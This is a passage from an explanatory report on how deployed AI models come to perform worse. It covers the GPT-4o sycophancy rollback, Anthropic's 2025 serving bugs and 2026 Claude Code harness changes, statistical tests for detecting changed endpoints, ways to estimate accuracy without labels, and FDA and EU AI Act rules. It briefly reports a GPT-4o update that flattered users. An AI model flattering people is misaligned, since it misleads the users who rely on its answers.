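These details come from OpenAI's second account. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI's admission that it overrode a warning makes the second account more credible, since the company had little reason to invent such a mistake. But OpenAI did not publish the trial results or say how many testers had raised concerns.

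### Three bugs in August 2025

In early August 2025, Claude users began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the company's models.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 to 18 September |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
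| The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | From 4 September |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the fault was active had at least one request go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers while others got none. Fewer than 0.0004% of requests made to Claude through Google's cloud service went to the wrong servers.

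The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English reply, or obvious syntax errors into code.

The third bug had a longer history. Anthropic's chips did some calculations with 16-bit numbers and others with more precise 32-bit ones. Because of this rounding problem, different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program could then drop the most probable token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

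Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

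Users therefore noticed first, but their early reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic began to investigate in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It didn't immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's server change. The first fix for the routing fault came 30 days after the fault began and reached all of Anthropic's cloud partners two weeks later.

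Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens. It said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Nothing in the postmortem contradicts this, but outsiders can't verify it.

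### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but not developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and it explained the change in the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change, which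 it called the wrong trade-off.

The company also says it never intentionally degrades its models, which is consistent with this change because the model itself stayed the same. But a deliberate decision gave people who left the setting alone less reasoning, and they had no reason to care which part of the product had changed.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so the model can refer back to why it made an edit. To make idle sessions cheaper to resume, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had acted. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster.

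This change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trial use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later asked its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

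The third change came on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to write long replies. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

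A 3% drop on one evaluation out of several could be chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, though the models are closely related. Anthropic also didn't need strong evidence to justify removing a line that only shortened replies, because removing it did little harm.

Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. It reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

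### An unchanged model can still get worse

The four cases involve eight changes, counting the June version of GPT-4 as one. Only the GPT-4 and GPT-4o updates appear to have changed the model's weights. The other six changed how requests reached a server, how chips selected tokens, or which instructions and context the harness gave the model. Comparing the old and new weights would not have revealed any of those six. Four published cases are too few to show how common each cause is, especially since companies choose which failures to describe.

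The developers' average scores did not reveal the problems, for different reasons. A flattering model can still solve maths problems, so there was no reason for OpenAI's scores on tests of other skills to change. A test session that runs without a pause never triggers a bug that occurs only after an hour of inactivity.

At first, the routing fault was too rare to affect an average much. Suppose correctly routed requests succeed 80% of the time and misrouted ones 40%.

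| Requests sent to the wrong server | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| 0.8% | 79.7% |
| 16% | 73.6% |

On a test of 1,000 requests, chance alone can move the average by two points, which would hide the drop when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. The drop at 16% would be clear, but only if the test requests passed through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic's decision to run evaluations continuously on its live systems suggests that its earlier tests did not cover routing well.

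### Why overlapping faults looked like noise

The Claude Code changes overlapped, and each affected a different group of users.

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower default effort, lost reasoning |
| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning |
| 10 to 15 April | None |
| 16 to 19 April | Length limit |

A programmer who had set effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed no problems before 16 April. A colleague who used the default effort and left sessions idle over long lunch breaks would have had trouble from 4 March and more from 26 March, then six good days in April before the length limit was introduced. If both had posted about their experience in late March, their accounts would have conflicted even though both were accurate.

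When a developer combines complaints about several faults, the total rises and falls without an obvious starting date. Fixing one fault doesn't end the complaints, so engineers may wrongly conclude that they fixed the wrong thing. In August 2025 the symptoms also differed. Stray Thai characters and a weak answer from the wrong server looked like separate incidents, and they were. Statistical change detection can help, particularly when developers apply it to each product and group of users separately.

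### Complaints without a confirmed cause

In the two Anthropic cases, users correctly reported a change well before the company confirmed it. But these cases are well known because Anthropic found a cause, and investigations that find none are less likely to become public. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) is an exception. It describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, investigated complaints of a steady decline. The team found no single large fault and blamed a mixture of smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

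Even a stable assistant will seem to get worse to some people. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of tasks, and a million people each give it ten tasks a week. By chance alone, about 45,000 of them will see at least nine successes in one week and at most six in the next. About as many will see the opposite, but they have less reason to post about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe another common explanation, that people notice more of a chatbot's limits the more they use it. They may also give it harder tasks once it has handled the easy ones. And a prompt refined for an old model may work badly with a new one, even if the new model is better at the task.

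Outages can add to the impression that a model has declined. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, an article on an anonymous website, lists several periods of raised error rates for Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and suggests that users experienced these and the earlier bugs as a single decline. Its evidence that complaints continued after the April fixes includes a single social media post with 1,582 views, which is weak evidence of how many users had problems.

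Complaints that GPT-6 Astra got worse in September 2026 are also unverified, because an impression of decline does not establish that the model or its harness changed. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI first gave Astra to business customers with access to its cybersecurity platform, then extended it to all paying customers. The new users probably brought different tasks and expectations, which could increase complaints even if quality stayed the same. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of security specialists, so a subscriber who had read about Astra's test results could mistake that restriction for a decline.

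Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the Claude Code faults. A saved prompt with its date, settings and earlier answers is more useful than a general impression that the assistant has become lazy, because engineers can run the prompt again.

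## How can anyone tell that a system in use has become worse?

An engineer who reruns a saved prompt and gets a different answer has some evidence of a change, but not of a decline. The new answer may be just as good, or the difference may be due to chance. A system can also become worse without changing, as when a chatbot still gives last year's tax threshold. Outsiders can test for change fairly easily, but showing a decline is harder because it usually requires correct answers for comparison.

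### Comparing samples of text

Software usually sends requests to a language model through an interface called an API, and each address where a company offers a model is called an endpoint. Several companies may offer the same open model. Some save money by quantising it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits, and don't always tell their customers.

A model normally chooses its words at random, so two different answers prove nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two collections of answers to the same prompts. One comes from the endpoint and the other from a reference, such as the original weights or the same endpoint a month earlier. The similarity of two answers depends on how many positions contain the same character or token, and the distance between the collections is:

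distance = average similarity within the first + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them

If answers within each collection match at 30% of positions and answers from different collections match at 24%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. For two collections from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large it could be by chance, a program can shuffle the answers between the collections many times and recalculate the distance each time.

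With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this in the paper and said they did not share the results with any provider before publication.

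Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, compare features of the text a model produces, such as its sentiment and the variety of its vocabulary. The comparison could also hint at what changed, but they tested it mainly on older OpenAI models, most of which are no longer available.

### One letter in, one token out

Sampling whole answers every hour gets expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead send the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because of the rounding described earlier, so the method compares averages. In this invented example, each average covers ten requests.

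| Token | Average before | Average after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| "The" | −1.60 | −1.54 | 0.06 |
| "Hello" | −3.00 | −3.30 | 0.30 |

The test statistic is the average gap, here 0.16. A permutation test shows whether chance could explain it. A program pools the 20 replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the average gap. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a gap of 0.16 or more, the p-value is 0.003 and the endpoint has very probably changed.

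Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with two others on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The AUC measures how well each method distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones. The cost is for hourly monitoring at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

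They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Because they did not know when the endpoints had really changed, they used a stricter rule than the permutation test. The statistic had to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. All but three of the suspected changes affected open models, which users might expect to be the most stable. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

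*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log-probabilities. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but for a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that the first token varies from run to run. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the first token no longer varies.

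To find such prompts, a program sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those that produce different replies. It runs each prompt it keeps 50 times as a reference, then later runs five of them three times each. If a prompt has two equally likely replies, its three runs will agree by chance a quarter of the time. All five prompts will give matching replies across their three runs only about once in 1,000 checks.

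The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method needs tied prompts, which a search of 131 endpoints found at only 78% of them. It also needs a separate search for each endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints.

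### What a detected change leaves open

None of these tests shows whether the model got better or worse. On programming tasks, the distance that Gao and colleagues measured accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Two versions of a Llama model both failed almost every task, but they were far apart by this measure because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense.

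The tests don't identify the cause either. New hardware can shift log-probabilities just as new weights can. At one endpoint, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it splits text into tokens.

An unchanged result is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong for users. A monitor that sends requests directly to the model can't detect faults in a product's harness, like those in Claude Code in 2026. It can also miss faults that affect few requests. When 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, an hourly probe would have been misrouted about once every five days, too rarely to change an average noticeably. Chauvin and colleagues therefore present their method as an alarm that should trigger more thorough tests.

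### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Labels for current inputs can be expensive or arrive late. A hospital may not learn for months which of today's scans showed cancer. Several methods therefore estimate accuracy from the system's outputs alone.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled cases is to average the system's confidence, but this estimate is too high if the system is overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. Suppose a classifier is right on 850 of 1,000 labelled test cases. A program finds the confidence level that exactly 850 cases exceed, say 0.62. If 76% of this month's unlabelled cases exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 76%. The estimate is correct as long as the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right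 answers below it.

A third method trains the same network twice and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which the two copies disagree. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each method's estimate and the true accuracy.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs for ImageNet's categories | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
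| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Altered photographs of living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| The same, with subgroups missing from the training data | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The threshold was the most accurate method throughout, but it had an error of 11 points on new subgroups, where an operator most needs a warning. With an error that large, the operator cannot tell a healthy system from a failing one.

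Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different accuracies. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients are ill. Scans look cloudy for 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, so a classifier that labels cloudy scans "ill" and the rest "healthy" is right 90% of the time. Later, the share of cloudy scans rises from 26% to 50%. If illness has become more common and looks the same as before, accuracy is still 90%. If something else is producing more cloudy scans and a cloudy scan means illness as often as before, accuracy has fallen to 83%. The clinic can't tell which has happened from the scans alone.

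In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to check one such assumption. Miller and colleagues had shown that models' accuracies on old and new data often fall along a line, but fitting that line requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues instead measured how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. They plotted this agreement on the old data against agreement on the new data for many pairs of neural networks. When the accuracies formed a line, the agreements formed nearly the same line.

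For the satellite images, the agreement line predicts that a model with 60% accuracy on the old images will get 54.8% on the new ones. The accuracy line, fitted with labels, gives 53.1%. Across the datasets where the pattern held, the average error was two points or less. For the tissue slides, where accuracy at the old hospitals was a poor predictor of accuracy at the new one, the agreements were just as scattered. An operator can tell from this scatter not to trust the estimate. The method needs a collection of models, and the two lines match only for neural networks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the method to large pre-trained models.

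More recently, researchers have tried to rely less on a single model's confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a second, broadly trained model, because the model under test may be biased on the new data. Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the confidence separately for each category, since overconfidence is often worse when some categories are rare. Even a poor estimate can help an operator decide which areas to check first. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, found that ranking areas by estimated performance is more reliable when the true differences between them are large.

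*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts a language model's accuracy from how consistently it handles questions with several steps. A line fitted to eleven models with known accuracy predicted a twelfth model's accuracy to within about three points on average. However, all twelve models answered questions from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show that the line would hold when users' questions change.

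A small number of human labels makes these estimates much safer. *PRECISE* (2026) builds on prediction-powered inference, which uses a labelled sample to correct an automatic grader. Suppose a language model grades 10,000 answers and accepts 84%. People then grade a random 200 of those answers and accept 79%, while the model accepted 85% of the same 200. The model's acceptance rate on the sample was six points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 78%. If people and the model disagreed on 20 of the 200, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, compared with 5.6 for the human grades alone. The 200 answers must come from current use, or the correction will fit the wrong inputs.

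### How many questions reveal a three-point drop?

An operator can also keep a set of questions with known answers and score the system on it repeatedly. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. If the operator asks different questions before and after the drop, each test needs about 2,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Asking the same questions both times usually takes fewer, because most of them have the same result twice and add no noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend the paired test used earlier for negative flips. Their formula for its power gives the number of questions needed for the same two error rates:

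N ≈ 6.2 × f ÷ d²

Here d is the drop in accuracy and f is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction.

| Share of results that change | Questions needed to detect a 3-point drop |
|---|---|
| 5% | 340 |
| 10% | 690 |
| 20% | 1,370 |
| 34% | 2,300 |

The last row describes an erratic system that has the same chance of success on every question. Pairing brings no advantage for such a system.

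Kübler and colleagues compressed part of the Llama 3.1 8B model's working memory and calculations, which lowered its score by 0.79 points across several tests. An analysis that treated the two scores as independent missed the drop, but the paired test showed that chance would produce such a result only about twice in 100,000 comparisons. They also suggest dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change, which shortened one test by almost half. This makes small declines cheaper to detect, but an operator should keep some easy questions to catch severe failures.

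A fixed test won't reveal that users have started asking about different topics. The cost of repeated testing also adds up. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a public project that tested five language models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Why checking every day needs a different test

A 5% risk of a false alarm is acceptable for one comparison. If an operator repeats the test daily and the results are independent, the risk of at least one false alarm is 79% after 30 days, and the operator can expect about 18 false alarms in a year. The operator can lower the daily risk until the risk for the whole year is 5%, but the number of questions needed in the 10% row then rises from 690 to about 2,200 a day.

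A sequential test avoids much of this cost by adding up evidence from day to day. Chauvin and colleagues suggest one for future work on API monitoring, the CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose an operator draws 200 questions a day from a large collection, and the system normally gets 80% right. The chart keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 80 − today's score − 1.5)

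The 1.5 is half the drop the operator wants to detect. A score of 76% adds 2.5 to the total and a score of 80% subtracts 1.5, so ordinary bad days soon cancel out. After a lasting three-point drop, the total rises by an average of 1.5 a day. By a standard approximation, an alarm set at 12 gives about one false alarm in 540 days and detects the drop after an average of eight or nine days, or roughly 1,700 questions. A lower alarm level would detect the drop sooner but cause more false alarms.

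### What operators can do before and after a release

An operator can catch many problems by running the new version beside the old one on real requests while users see only the old answers. For a classifier, reviewers need to check only the cases where the versions differ, because the new version can't have introduced an error where they agree. The comparison uses the current mix of inputs, which a saved test may not. It works less well for conversations, because the user's next message responds to the old version's reply, and for agents, because a version running in the background can't take real actions such as booking a flight.

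Releasing the new version to a small group shows how people react to it, but a small group generates little data. Suppose users complain in 1% of sessions, and a new fault causes one more complaint per 1,000 sessions. A trial with 2,000 sessions would produce about 22 complaints instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. With 200,000 sessions, there would be about 2,200 complaints instead of 2,000, far too many extra to be chance. Anthropic missed its 2025 faults despite releasing to small groups first, and OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

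Waiting before widening the release helps catch faults that take time to appear, such as a bug that affects only sessions left idle for an hour. But no reasonable waiting period would have revealed the full effect of Anthropic's routing fault, which stayed rare for 24 days until an unrelated change to the servers made it affect more requests.

Keeping the old version available limits the harm once a fault is found, because engineers can switch back to it. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Engineers can also run the prompt from a user's complaint on both versions to test whether the new one is at fault. If both now fail, the cause probably lies in the inputs or in software the two versions share.

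Users have reported faults that the developers' tests missed, including those caused by all three of Anthropic's changes to Claude Code. Their reports are best at revealing faults they can easily see, such as stray characters, forgotten instructions or an irritating tone. Reports are much less useful for finding plausible wrong answers, because people often accept them, as Zhou and colleagues found. An operator who relies on complaints therefore also needs to grade a random sample of answers that nobody complained about.

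### Rules for medical devices and high-risk systems

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review the change first. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan, which covers specified future changes. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

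A plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an X-ray classifier might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and set a minimum sensitivity for each patient group. Under the plan, the company can release the retrained version without another application only if it meets every criterion. This works well for regressions that the company's tests can detect, but it doesn't by itself address the case where an unchanged classifier performs worse because a hospital's patients have changed.

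The EU's AI Act covers that case more directly. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Organisations that use such a system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks. The Act also has a form of advance approval, since a change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment does not require a new assessment.

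These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot or programming assistant is usually not a high-risk system, so most of the regressions described in the previous section would fall outside Article 72 even then.
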